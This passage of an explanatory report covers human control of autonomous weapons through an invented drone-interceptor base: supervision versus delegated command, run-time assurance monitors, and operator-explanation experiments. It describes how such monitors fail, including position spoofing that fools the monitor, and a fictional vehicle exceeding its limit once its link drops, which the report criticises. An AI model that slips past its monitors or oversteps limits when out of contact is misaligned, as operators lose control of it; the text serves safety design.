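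A short version of the table for the invented system might look like this.

| Task | Who does it | Who can assist | Operator must observe | Operator must foresee | Operator must be able to direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather: find flying objects | Machine | Operator, using reports from guards | Which sensors are working | Where coverage is poor | Where the cameras point |
| Analyse: classify them | Machine | Operator, using the camera picture and flight schedule | Class and uncertainty | Which objects the recogniser tends to confuse | The label, by correcting it |
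| Choose: single intruder | Operator | Machine, by proposing a launch | Time left and friendly aircraft nearby | That nothing launches without approval | The launch, by approving or refusing it |
| Choose: massed attack in a closed zone | Machine | Operator, by exempting an object | Zone boundary and launches under way | What will trigger a launch | Automatic launching, by suspending it |
| Act: intercept | Machine | Operator, while the link holds | Interceptor's position and state of the link | What the interceptor does if the link drops | The interceptor, by recalling it |

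The classification row does not show that the operator can check the recogniser's label against the camera picture when there is a single intruder, but has no time to do so when there are five. The recogniser then becomes a single point of failure, and a visiting helicopter's safety depends on the commander's decision to close the zone to friendly aircraft. The system also depends on people for information. If nobody enters a change to the flight schedule, it will compare a friendly aircraft with the wrong list.

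### Looking for failures at the design stage

The Marine Corps study left out failures, but a team can analyse them before there is anything to test. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025), from the engineering firm Synoptix, proposes a way to do this. "Left shifting" means moving work earlier in the project. Analysts first draw a diagram of what the person and the machine each do, and mark every point where information passes between them. They then apply a general list of failure types to each point, adapting the list to the system, and trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

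For information that goes from machine to person, the list raises questions about both the output and the user. Is the output accurate, and do its errors follow a pattern? Does the same input always produce the same output, and does a small change in the input produce a large change in the output? Does the system report its uncertainty, and how well does it work near the limits of the conditions it was built for? Might the user rely on the output for something the designer never intended, or ignore it altogether?

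Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with a hypothetical assistant that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. If a recommendation takes too long to understand, one controller may start to ignore the assistant, while another may follow its advice without understanding it. The same fault can lead to too little reliance or too much, and training operators to trust the assistant more would make overreliance worse.

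In the invented base-defence system, suppose the recogniser labels an object a drone whenever its confidence exceeds 80 per cent. If the confidence hovers around that figure, the label will switch on and off, and a launch proposal may vanish as the operator reaches for the button. Engineers can steady the label by keeping it until the confidence falls to, say, 60 per cent, a technique called hysteresis. But the system will then keep a wrong label for longer too, which matters if the object is actually a helicopter. A team that spots this problem on a diagram can still give the operator's correction priority over the held label.

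The method is easy to try because it needs little more than a diagram and people who know the job, but its value is unproven. Larwood and colleagues give no fixed procedure for tracing failures, and their one worked example cannot show that the method finds problems an ordinary safety analysis would miss.

### Live supervision or delegated command

The team still has to decide whether a person supervises the machine's choices as it makes them or sets limits on them beforehand. Boardman and McNeish describe six dimensions of human control that apply to both arrangements. They ask how far the person:

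- has freedom of choice
- can change the system's behaviour
- has time to do so
- understands the situation
- understands the system
- can predict what it will do.

A NATO research group turned these dimensions into sample requirements, with blanks for each project to fill in. One requires the system to give a trained person enough time to understand the situation, decide and act, and the project must specify how much time that is. A person with less time has only what delegates at the United Nations talks call nominal control. Their presence satisfies the policy, and they may take the blame, but they can't affect the outcome.

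Live supervision lets the operator use information that nobody had when setting the limits. An operator who sees a helicopter on the camera can refuse a launch that every rule permits. If the laboratory results hold in the field, regularly making choices also better prepares the operator to take over. But Boardman and McNeish note that live supervision may not be feasible when an enemy blocks communications, the response has to be faster than a person can manage, there are too many machines to watch, or the information is too complex to follow. Control in advance may then be the only option, and it requires people to think through the legal and ethical contingencies before the mission starts.

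In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want armed forces to move away from direct supervision as their model for controlling machines and adapt mission command instead. In mission command, commanders say what they want to achieve and why, and leave subordinates to decide how. The commander's intent sets out the purpose, method and desired end state of an operation. A machine would carry out that intent by itself, within limits that testers had certified. Hepworth and colleagues argue that constant supervision gives up the speed that makes autonomy worth having and depends on radio links that an enemy can attack. It also fits poorly with the chain of command, through which armed forces already assign responsibility.

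In a fictional example, a robotic vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes, puts concealment ahead of speed and tells the vehicle to report any deviation that would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. When dust makes the vehicle easier to see, it slows down. This adds 2 to 3 per cent, which is within its authority. Then a fallen tree forces a detour of 7 per cent. The vehicle asks for guidance, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour afterwards, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

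Hepworth and colleagues think a good human subordinate would have done the same. This is also the weakest point of their proposal, because the limit stopped binding the vehicle as soon as the link failed, so an enemy could loosen a machine's limits by jamming its radio. A machine also can't be held to account for exceeding an order, as a human subordinate can. The American directive takes the opposite approach and requires a weapon that cannot keep to the intended time and area to stop or ask its operator. The story is also not evidence that a real machine could interpret an order this well. Hepworth and colleagues accept that it may not be possible to predict an AI system's actions in every circumstance, and they rely on constraints to shape its choices.

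Delegating a decision to the machine is still the better choice where human supervision would be in name only, provided that the buyer separates limits the machine may relax from limits it may never cross. For each limit, the buyer also has to state what the machine does when it loses contact with its operator. A machine can reasonably exceed a travel-time limit to save a life, but the hypothetical interceptors should never cross the village, whether or not an operator can reach them.

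The invented system needs both live approval and automatic launching, so somebody has to decide when it switches to automatic. If it switched by itself whenever it counted five intruders, it could launch a salvo at a flock of birds that the recogniser misread. An operator who had to switch it by hand might have too little time in a surprise attack. The commander could reduce both risks by authorising automatic launches in advance, only for hours when the zone is closed to friendly aircraft, and by letting the operator suspend them at any time.

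## Making the system's behaviour predictable

A commander who authorises automatic launches in advance has to know what the interceptors will do, because nobody will approve each flight. A supplier may offer a success rate from trials as evidence, but this shows only that the system produced reliable results under the trial's conditions. It does not show that the system is repeatable, meaning that it acts the same way whenever the same situation recurs, or that an operator can predict its actions.

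### Reliable, repeatable and foreseeable

A system can have one of these qualities and lack the others. An aircraft whose route planner picks at random among several good routes may reach the target every time but never fly the same path twice. A recogniser that labels every microlight aircraft a drone is repeatable but always wrong about microlights. A steering network may turn a vehicle left at the same point on every run, although no operator could have predicted the turn.

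A buyer should list the actions that an operator must be able to predict and leave the system free to vary the rest. In the hypothetical base-defence system, the operator needs to know whether an interceptor will launch, what it will chase and where it will stop, but has little need to know which side of a hangar it will pass.

Learned components weaken all three qualities. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) describes "brittleness", a rapid drop in performance outside the conditions in the training data, sometimes after changes that a person would consider irrelevant. More varied training data only partly solves this. In the paper's example, engineers train a weapon on many landscapes but validate it only in temperate Europe. Each round of adjustment fits the weapon more closely to European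 conditions, so it may perform badly in the tropics even though its training covered them.

A network whose settings are frozen normally gives the same output for the same input, so a supplier can truthfully call it repeatable. But a camera never records exactly the same picture twice, and a slight change in the picture can change the label the network gives it. The operator also has no written rule to learn and has to guess one from the cases they have seen.

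A change of surroundings has a similar effect, as in Marijan's example of the reconnaissance system moved from Ukraine to a desert. Geopolitical Hub's *Black Box paradox* notes that systems that behave predictably in simulation often surprise their users in the field, where the systems face unanticipated inputs and deliberate deception. It says Holland Michel attributes these surprises to poor training, unverified data and shifting environments such as cities at war.

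When several machines work together, their failures may not be independent. Suppose an interceptor misses its target once in 20 attempts. If misses were independent, two interceptors sent at the same intruder would both miss once in 400 attempts. If a shared software fault causes the misses, both could miss as often as once in 20. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating safety-critical engineering, reports that faults common to every identical copy are the main concern about dependent failures in the digital controls of nuclear plants, where the established defence is to use different designs. Results are also harder to repeat with several machines, because the outcome may depend on which interceptor's message arrives a few milliseconds earlier. Five interceptors are also harder to predict than one because, like the drones in a swarm, they react to one another.

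### Limits on place and time

The simplest remedy is to restrict where and when the system may act, as the ban on crossing the village does. But a geographic limit is useful only if the machine can physically stay within it.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial led by a US Air Force researcher, distinguishes states that a rule allows from states that are safe. A state is safe only if the machine can still keep to the rule from there. A car travelling towards a wall at 100 miles an hour and two feet away from it has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but it can no longer avoid hitting it.

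For the invented interceptor, the distance it needs in order to stop is

distance = v² / (2a) + v × t

where v is its speed, a its braking and t the delay before braking starts. Suppose it flies at 20 metres a second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 400 / 10 = 40 metres to stop. A delay of half a second adds 10 metres, so it must begin its stop at least 50 metres from the boundary.

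If the commander permits flight only within a circle of 500 metres radius, the interceptor can fly outwards at full speed only within the inner 450 metres, which is (450 / 500)², or 81 per cent, of the permitted area. A delay of 1.5 seconds increases the margin from 50 to 70 metres and reduces the share to 74 per cent. With the original delay, an uncertainty of 10 metres in the interceptor's position would reduce the share from 81 to 77 per cent.

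The delay depends partly on the design. If a computer on the ground has to notice the problem and send a stop command by radio, the delay includes the transmission time, and jamming may prevent the command from ever arriving. An onboard check avoids both problems. A buyer can use the calculation to compare the two designs in square metres of defended ground.

Software can recalculate the margin from the interceptor's current speed and direction instead of using a fixed ring, which leaves more of the circle usable. At 10 metres a second, for example, the interceptor needs only 15 metres to stop, so 94 per cent of the circle remains. A fixed ring is easier for the operator to picture, so a buyer who chooses the moving margin should have the console draw it.

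### Familiar behaviour and visible intentions

Inside the limits, designers can make the machine behave in ways that operators already know. Hobbs and colleagues report that people trust a recovery manoeuvre that is easy to understand and consistent with their training. This helped pilots accept automatic ground collision avoidance, which rolls a fighter level and pulls it up much as a pilot would. A small set of fixed manoeuvres also takes less computing power, and engineers can verify each one in advance.

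A hypothetical interceptor might always respond to a lost target by stopping, hovering for five seconds and flying home at a set height. A learned controller might find a quicker way home, but a guard or helicopter pilot who has seen this routine once will know what to expect next time.

The console can also display what the system is about to do. The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* by McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018), from the American research organisation MITRE, treats predictability as a forward-looking form of observability. By its definition, a predictable system shows its future intentions and activities, and projects how the situation will develop on its current course. The invented console could show a countdown to the next automatic launch, the intended target and each interceptor's expected path.

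Some learned controllers have no stored plan to display, such as a steering network that turns the latest sensor readings into the next command ten times a second. Engineers can simulate the interceptor's next few seconds, but they have to assume how the intruder will move, so the path shown on the screen may be wrong. Alternatively, the buyer can require a planner that fixes the interceptor's path for several seconds at a time. The display will then be accurate, but the interceptor will respond more slowly when the intruder turns.

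### Predictable and legible motion

People without a console have only the machine's movement to go by. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) separated two qualities that engineers had tended to treat as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who does not know the goal can work it out quickly.

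Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, set out the mathematics. They assume that observers expect efficient movement. Let C[ξ] be the cost of a path ξ, for example its length. The most predictable path from a start S to a goal G is the cheapest one:

predictable path = arg min C[ξ], over all paths ξ from S to G

Any other path has a predictability score of exp(−C[ξ]), which falls as the cost rises.

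For legibility, the observer has seen only the first part of the path, from S to some point Q, and compares the possible goals. The inferred goal is the one with the highest probability given that part:

inferred goal = arg max P(G | S→Q)

P(G | S→Q) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C[S→Q]) × ∫exp(−C[Q→G]) / ∫exp(−C[S→G])

P(G) is how likely the goal seemed at the outset. One integral sums over all paths from Q to the goal, and the other over all paths from S to the goal. A goal becomes more probable if the movement so far would be a sensible way to start towards it. Motion is more legible when the correct goal stands out sooner.

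An invented case shows how the two can differ. Two intruders hover 300 metres north of an interceptor, one 50 metres to the left of its centre line and the other 50 metres to the right. The interceptor's target is the one on the right. Assume that both targets seem equally likely at first, that every 10 metres of flight adds one unit of cost, and that only the shortest path counts in each integral.

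| Path | Length | Probability of the right-hand target after 100 metres of northward progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the target | 304 m | 69% |
| First out to the right, then due north | 312 m | 91% |

The straight path is more predictable, since anyone who knew the target would expect it. The bent path is more legible, but it adds about 8 metres, or 0.4 seconds at full speed, and roughly halves the predictability score.

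Dragan and colleagues' experiments confirmed that predictability and legibility can conflict in practice. Designers should also limit how far they exaggerate a robot's motion. In *Generating Legible Motion* by Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), legibility improved as long as the motion stayed within a bound on how surprising it could be. Beyond that bound, the motion confused people and made them less confident about the robot's intent.

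These experiments used novices watching goal-directed movements, such as a robot reaching for an object, so the numbers do not apply to drones. Dragan and Srinivasa also say that a basic difficulty is finding out which cost function each observer expects the robot to minimise. A trained operator and a passing guard may expect different things. A sensible division for the invented system is to give the operator a display and predictable paths, and to use legible motion where someone without a display might be in danger. For example, if an interceptor turns early and plainly away from a visiting helicopter, the pilot can tell sooner that the helicopter is not its target.

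### Run-time assurance

The measures described so far work best with software that engineers can analyse. A learned controller may break any limit that it was only trained to stay within, and testing cannot rule this out. According to *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022), verifying an autonomous flight controller by traditional means might take hundreds of billions of hours of tests.

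Run-time assurance avoids the need to verify the learned controller in full. A simpler, verified program checks each command during operation and steps in when necessary. *GURU* traces the switching form of this idea, the Simplex architecture, to work by Sha in 2001. It has three parts besides the learned controller: a monitor, a switching rule and a backup controller. In the invented interceptor they might run ten times a second, as follows:

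1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as accelerating towards the intruder.
2. The monitor predicts where the interceptor would be a tenth of a second later if it obeyed. It then simulates full braking from that point.
3. If the simulated stop ends inside the permitted circle, the switching rule passes the command on unchanged. Otherwise it discards the command and sends the backup controller's command, which is to brake.
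4. The backup controller keeps control until a release condition is met, for example until the interceptor is hovering and has a new course that leads inwards.

*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) gives the switching rule as a formula. In simplified notation,

command sent = u_des if the predicted next state is in the safe set; u_b otherwise

where u_des is the learned controller's command and u_b the backup's. The rule works because it never accepts a command that would make braking too late. If the interceptor can stop in time now, it either moves to another point from which it can stop in time or starts braking at once. Provided that the predictions are right, it stays inside the circle whatever the learned controller proposes.

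Engineers can concentrate the most demanding verification on the monitor, the rule and the backup. Hobbs and colleagues say this work does not get harder as the learned controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it when that controller changes, though they still want some independent confidence in the learned controller. The operator also benefits, because even if they cannot predict the interceptor's path, they know it will stay in the circle and brake near the edge.

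A hard switch can be abrupt. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, blend the two commands instead:

command sent = (1 − λ) × desired command + λ × backup command

The value of λ is close to zero far from a limit and rises to one at the edge of the safe region. The system flew on the X-62A, a modified F-16, in September 2024. A human pilot took the place of the untrusted controller and tried to break through limits on height, airspace and g-force. The system completed all 14 test points and kept the aircraft within its height and airspace limits.

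The flights also revealed some drawbacks. G-forces exceeded their limits by fractions of a g because the system relied on a simplified model of the aircraft. When the pilot kept pushing against a height limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted back and forth. The system also began to intervene rather far from the altitude floor. Singletary and colleagues could have damped the bobbing by taking more control away from the pilot, but they chose to preserve the pilot's authority.

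None of these flight tests used a learned controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a related safety filter to a neural network's commands, but in a simulation of the same aircraft. The flights are therefore good evidence that the filter can keep a real aircraft within limits, but only indirect evidence of how it would handle a neural network's commands.

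### How run-time assurance fails

A monitor enforces only the rules written into it. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested this by giving simulated cars faulty high-level commands to skip checkpoints, enter restricted areas or waste the remaining fuel. Monitors that checked for collisions and road safety detected none of these faults, because a car can follow such commands while driving safely. With a standard switching monitor, 44 per cent of missions succeeded, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that also predicted whether the mission could still succeed raised the figure to 73 per cent and cut the share of runs that entered restricted areas from 31 to 15 per cent. Even the better monitor failed often, so a buyer should ask for a monitor's measured failure rate as well as its list of rules.

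Some rules are too hard for a simple monitor to check. A short program can check whether an interceptor is inside a circle, but not whether an object is a drone or a helicopter, which is why the base needs the learned recogniser. Run-time assurance can therefore limit where an interceptor launched by mistake flies, but it cannot prevent the mistake. Blocking launches against anything that transmits a friendly identification signal is a partial safeguard, but it does not help if the helicopter's transmitter is off.

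The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the monitor's information. If an enemy falsifies the satellite navigation signal so that the reported position is wrong by 100 metres, the hypothetical interceptor may cross the village while its monitor calculates that the interceptor is well inside the circle. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checks for missing signals and implausible values. A second source of position, such as a camera that recognises landmarks, would let the monitor compare the two positions.

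Wind, a heavy battery or worn motors can make the real stopping distance longer than the calculated one. A wider margin helps, but it produces more false alarms, in which the backup interrupts a flight that was in no danger. If there are too many false alarms, operators will switch the protection off. Near the boundary, a switching system may also "chatter", changing rapidly between the two controllers. Hysteresis or a stricter release condition prevents this but keeps the backup in control for longer.

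Two monitors can issue incompatible commands. At the edge of the circle, one may command an interceptor to brake while another commands it to swerve outwards to avoid a neighbour. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, and may break the other limit in the meantime. A single monitor that accounts for both dangers can find a better manoeuvre, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. With separate monitors, the buyer has to rank the limits before the supplier builds the switch.

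The backup action may itself be unsuitable. Hovering is safe for the hypothetical interceptor over an empty field, but it may be dangerous in a helicopter's approach path. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover and needs somewhere to circle.

Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance where a simple controller can do the job, because the extra parts add cost, need testing and give a hacker more to attack. In the invented system, if a plain pursuit rule catches nearly as many drones as a learned steering network, the base is better off with the plain rule, and the buyer can confine the learned software to recognition.

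### Predictability to the enemy

An attacker can learn the system's limits by probing, just as they can learn the recogniser's rules. Interceptors that always brake 50 metres short of a boundary reveal where it is. The attacker can then hover just beyond it, or lure interceptors to the edge and send the real attack from the other side. The attacker could also exploit the backup controller, since a false position signal near the limit could make every interceptor brake.

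A possible reply is to keep the limits fixed and known to the operator, and vary the behaviour inside them. Besides varying the launch box, the invented system could choose at random among paths at most 5 per cent longer than the shortest. On the 304-metre flight described above, this would add at most 15 metres, or about three-quarters of a second. The operator would still know which target the interceptor was chasing, where it could not go and how it would stop. Run-time assurance suits this arrangement because the monitor applies the same limits to every variation.

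A designer could go further and make the motion misleading. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the mathematics of legibility to deception, so that a robot can move in a way that suggests the wrong goal to an observer. At an air base, however, friendly observers see the same movement. An interceptor that feints towards a helicopter may deceive the attacker, but it will also alarm the helicopter's pilot, who may swerve into the interceptor's real path. Choosing at random among ordinary paths carries less of this risk.

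Variation hides the system's next move better than it hides the limits, which the enemy will eventually find by repeated probing. The commander can shift the permitted zone, but must then brief every operator and pilot, and a crew that still relies on the old boundary may be worse off than one whose boundary the enemy knows. It is safer to assume that the enemy will learn the limits and to cover the ground beyond them with another defence. The case for fixed limits with variation inside them rests on reasoning more than on field trials, so the buyer should have a team of mock attackers probe the system over several nights. The system should also record each random choice so that anyone replaying an engagement can tell a deliberate variation from a fault.

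## Explaining the system's decisions to the operator

A log of the system's random choices helps an investigator who replays an engagement the next day, but it doesn't help an operator who has ten seconds to approve a launch. "Explainable" is therefore too vague a requirement, because a supplier could meet it with a report that nobody has time to read during an attack, or with a coloured bar that is no use to an investigator.

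### Who needs to know what, and when

Before a mission, commanders and operators need general knowledge of the system, such as which sensors it depends on and which objects it tends to confuse. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, gives the example of a robot that combines satellite images with ground sensor readings. An operator who knows this can take over if someone has tampered with the ground sensors.

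During an engagement, the operator has to decide only whether to let a particular action go ahead. Afterwards, investigators must reconstruct both what the machine computed and what the operator saw, but they have hours or weeks to do it. For the invented base-defence system, the needs might look like this.

| When | Who asks | Question | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a mission | Commander and operator | When does the recogniser go wrong? | Examples of past errors; a readable model, if one performs well enough |
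| Massed attack, ten seconds for each drone | Operator | Is anything here not a drone? | Class, camera picture and a warning of specific doubts |
| Single intruder, 50 seconds | Operator | Why a drone and not a helicopter? | Contrast with the rejected label; highlighted evidence |
| After an accident | Investigators | Did the machine malfunction, or did a person choose badly? | Log, and a rerun of the same software |

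Explanations are not always needed. *Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Hughes, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collects 330 design principles from 35 papers, and nine of the principles concern whether a task needs an explanation at all. The review lists ten characteristics of a good explanation: it should be adaptable, appropriately simple, traceable, interactive, time sensitive, accurate, consistent, controllable, conversational and understandable.

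A buyer should not copy that list straight into a contract. Fifteen of the papers came from healthcare and none from defence, and a doctor usually has more time to examine a system's explanation than an operator under attack. Hughes and colleagues accept that the characteristics conflict, and that a prompt explanation may matter more than a traceable one in a time-critical system. They also say that designers still lack good ways to measure qualities such as appropriate simplicity. Without those measures, a buyer cannot properly check a supplier's claim that its system has all ten characteristics.

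### Methods of explanation

The simplest explanation is a confidence figure. It is calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the labels given 80 per cent confidence are right. But a figure calibrated in trials may not be calibrated at a real base, where the mix of objects may differ. Suppose the invented recogniser correctly labels 95 per cent of drones and mistakes 5 per cent of other objects for drones. In a trial with 100 drones and 100 other objects, it produces 100 drone labels, of which 95 are right. At the base, perhaps one object in a hundred is a drone. Out of 10,000 objects, the recogniser would then correctly label 95 drones and wrongly label 495 birds, kites and aircraft as drones. Only about 16 per cent of its drone labels would be right, compared with 95 per cent in the trial, although the software has not changed. The buyer should ask what mix of objects the supplier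 used to calibrate the figure.

Highlighting shows which parts of a picture affected the label. In one method, software covers a small patch of the picture, runs the recogniser again and measures how far its confidence falls. It repeats this across the picture and colours the patches that made the most difference. The colours show where the evidence lies but not how the recogniser used it. A bright patch over a rotor would fit either a drone or a helicopter. Some other highlighting methods are less reliable. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned settings with random ones and found that several popular methods still produced much the same highlights.

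A contrast explains why the system chose one answer over another. For example, the hypothetical console might show that the recogniser would have labelled an object a helicopter if its span had been above three metres. This explanation is short, and the operator can check it against the radar. Contrasts suit a recogniser that works from measured quantities such as span and speed. If the recogniser works directly from pixels, the smallest change that flips the label may be a scatter of dots that means nothing to a person.

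A model that is readable by design, such as a short decision tree, needs no separate explanation because people can follow the rules it actually uses. However, it may recognise drones less well.

The system should keep a log for investigators that records the sensor data, the software version, the recogniser's score for every label, what the console displayed and what the operator did. Investigators can then rerun the same version of the recogniser on the same data and change one thing at a time, for example by removing the sun's glare from the picture, to find out what caused an error. They can't do this if the supplier has overwritten that version with an update.

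### The transparency model

Designers of military displays often start from the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. It adapts an older theory that people understand a situation by perceiving its elements, grasping what they mean and projecting what will happen next. An operator has to understand an autonomous system in the same way, so the model divides what the display should show into three levels.

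- Level 1 covers the system's current state, goal and proposed action. The invented console might show that interceptor 3 is ready and would go after track 12.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning. The console might add that track 12 has four visible rotors, sends no friendly identification signal and is not on the flight schedule.
- Level 3 covers the projected outcome and the uncertainty attached to it. The console might show an interception in 40 seconds over the north field, with the camera's view partly blocked.

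Chen and colleagues suggested that an operator short of time might need only the proposed action and the projected outcome. Bhaskara notes that nobody had tested this. Showing only those two things would be dangerous in the invented system. If the recogniser has mistaken a helicopter for a drone, the proposed action and the projected interception will both look normal. The operator could spot the mistake only from the evidence for the object's identity, so the console should keep some of that evidence on screen however little time there is.

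### Experiments on operators of uncrewed vehicles

The model has inspired a series of experiments. In the best known, *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered a second as an alternative. Each participant completed eight missions on each of three versions of the display, and the agent's recommendation was wrong in three of every eight. Bhaskara reports how often participants handled the advice correctly, and the last column is calculated from those rates.

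| Display | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 45% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 33% |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 19% |

Participants received five right recommendations and three wrong ones, and chose correctly in about 68, 80 and 86 per cent of missions respectively. Neither their workload nor their response time rose. Seeing the system's reasoning did most to help them accept good advice, while the statement of uncertainty mainly helped them reject bad advice.

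These gains are impressive, but the experiment tested explanations under favorable conditions. The agent erred because it lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence, and the supporting information on the display was always accurate. With a neural network, the operator may see a wrong label and an explanation that is also wrong.

Later results are more mixed. Bhaskara describes an experiment by Julia Wright and colleagues in which an agent recommended route changes for a convoy. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, but this benefit disappeared when it also gave the age of the fog report. The extra information was true and seemed relevant, but it left people unsure how to interpret it.

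In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two vehicles in each of 200 missions, with at most 25 seconds per mission. The software's advice was right three times in four. The simpler display showed how much weight the software gave to speed, fuel and the risk of discovery. The fuller display also showed how the software had scored each vehicle, so a careful user could see when it had missed a factor such as rain. Among students who saw no confidence figures, the fuller display raised acceptance of right advice from 85 to 91 per cent and shortened correct decisions from 11.9 to 10.7 seconds. But these students accepted wrong advice about as often with the fuller display (27 per cent) as with the simpler one (28 per cent), even though the fuller display contained the evidence of the mistake.

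The same experiment tested the effect of showing the software's confidence. About half the students also saw whether the software was "highly" confident (90 per cent) or "somewhat" confident (60 per cent). These figures were accurate, but showing them brought no overall gain. Students accepted wrong advice 36 per cent of the time when confidence was high and 26 per cent when it was low, but they also rejected more of the right advice when confidence was low. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an earlier study in which pilots used a confidence display when ice threatened their aircraft. Many of the pilots disagreed with every low-confidence recommendation, including the correct ones.

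This need not contradict Mercado's finding that showing uncertainty helped, because the two displays showed different things. Mercado's participants were told what was uncertain, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed, and could think about the fog. A score of 60 per cent gives a person nothing specific to look into. For the invented console, "radar lost this track for three seconds" is therefore probably a better warning than "72 per cent", though no experiment has compared the two.

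In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) used much the same task with 142 students to test whether people think harder when the machine supplies information but no recommendation. Recommendations raised accuracy from 85 to 89 per cent, although people were slightly better at noticing false information without them, at 94 per cent against 93. Extra information improved choices only when it came with a recommendation, and the time needed to read it raised the average for correct decisions from 14.2 to 17.8 seconds. Layout also affected speed. People decided four seconds faster with a display that set out how the software had reached its scores than with one that showed only the final scores, even though the first display contained more information.

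Transparency may help operators least when a system is reliable. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, an experiment by Gegoff and others, transparency helped people reject wrong advice when they knew the software was unreliable, but not when they knew it was highly reliable, perhaps because they no longer examined the display closely. A force buys a recogniser because it is reliable, so its operators will usually be in the second situation.

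Overall, the experiments favour showing operators the system's reasoning. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, about half with military tasks. It found a general benefit for people who respond to a system's proposals or supervise it, without added workload. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) used a base-defence task. But many of the participants were students at desktop computers, and even with the faster displays they took longer on average to decide than the ten seconds the invented operator has for each drone in a massed attack.

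### Why explanations often fail to help

Research outside vehicle control is less encouraging. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. Several teams built explanation methods and tested them on users. In a 2021 retrospective, David Gunning and colleagues reported that users preferred systems that explained themselves. Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need them, and the effort of interpreting them could cancel the benefit. They were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. User preference is therefore a poor test of an explanation, and a supplier's evidence that users are satisfied does not show that those users made better decisions.

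In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, people tended to worsen the result by overruling it at the wrong times. Giving people explanations or confidence figures did not significantly change this pattern.

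That finding supports removing the operator less strongly than a supplier might claim. Most of the experiments concerned civilian tasks and averaged over many decisions, so one wrong answer usually counted as much as another. At the invented base, shooting down a kite and shooting down a helicopter would count as equal classification errors. An operator who wrongly overrules the recogniser ten times a year but prevents one helicopter accident may lower average accuracy and still be worth having.

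Recent experiments help show why explanations have so little effect. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered difficult questions with 37 per cent accuracy alone and 49.8 per cent after seeing an AI's answer. Adding an explanation made them more confident but not more accurate, at 48.8 per cent. *Engaging with AI* (2025) likewise found that neither written nor visual explanations significantly changed how well people distinguished right advice from wrong.

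In 2023, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued convincingly that an explanation improves a decision only if it helps a person verify the answer, and that most explanations don't. A person can easily check a route drawn through a maze, but a heat map over a blurred object still leaves the viewer to decide what the object is. In the vehicle experiments, people could compare the software's stated assumptions with a map and the commander's messages, which may be why explanation did better there. On the invented console, an enlarged camera picture beside the flight schedule would help the operator verify the software's answer.

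Military development offers some evidence that explanations help users. The trade magazine JED (2025) describes RELAX, a project that adapts explanations to different users. Its developers created agents that did well in some situations and badly in others. They report that people who received explanations understood more accurately how the agents worked and used them more effectively. This is the developers' own account, but the set-up is sound because it rewards users for learning when to rely on the agent, so an explanation that merely increased trust would fail.

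Researchers have also begun to study targeting decisions more directly. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) uses a close replica of an AI aid for military targeting. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares American military cadets with the general public. Participants judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it is friendly or hostile, then see advice from an AI or a human analyst. The advice may be confident or hesitant, and right or wrong, and the researchers compare participants' decisions before and after seeing it.

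It is worth recording operators' decisions before they see the AI's advice, because otherwise nobody can tell what they would have decided without it. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) records decisions before and after the explanation, in a study of operators who look for cyberattacks on drones. It measures separately how well people adopt correct advice and how well they keep their own correct answer when the AI gives a different one. An explanation can improve the first and worsen the second, which a single trust score would hide.

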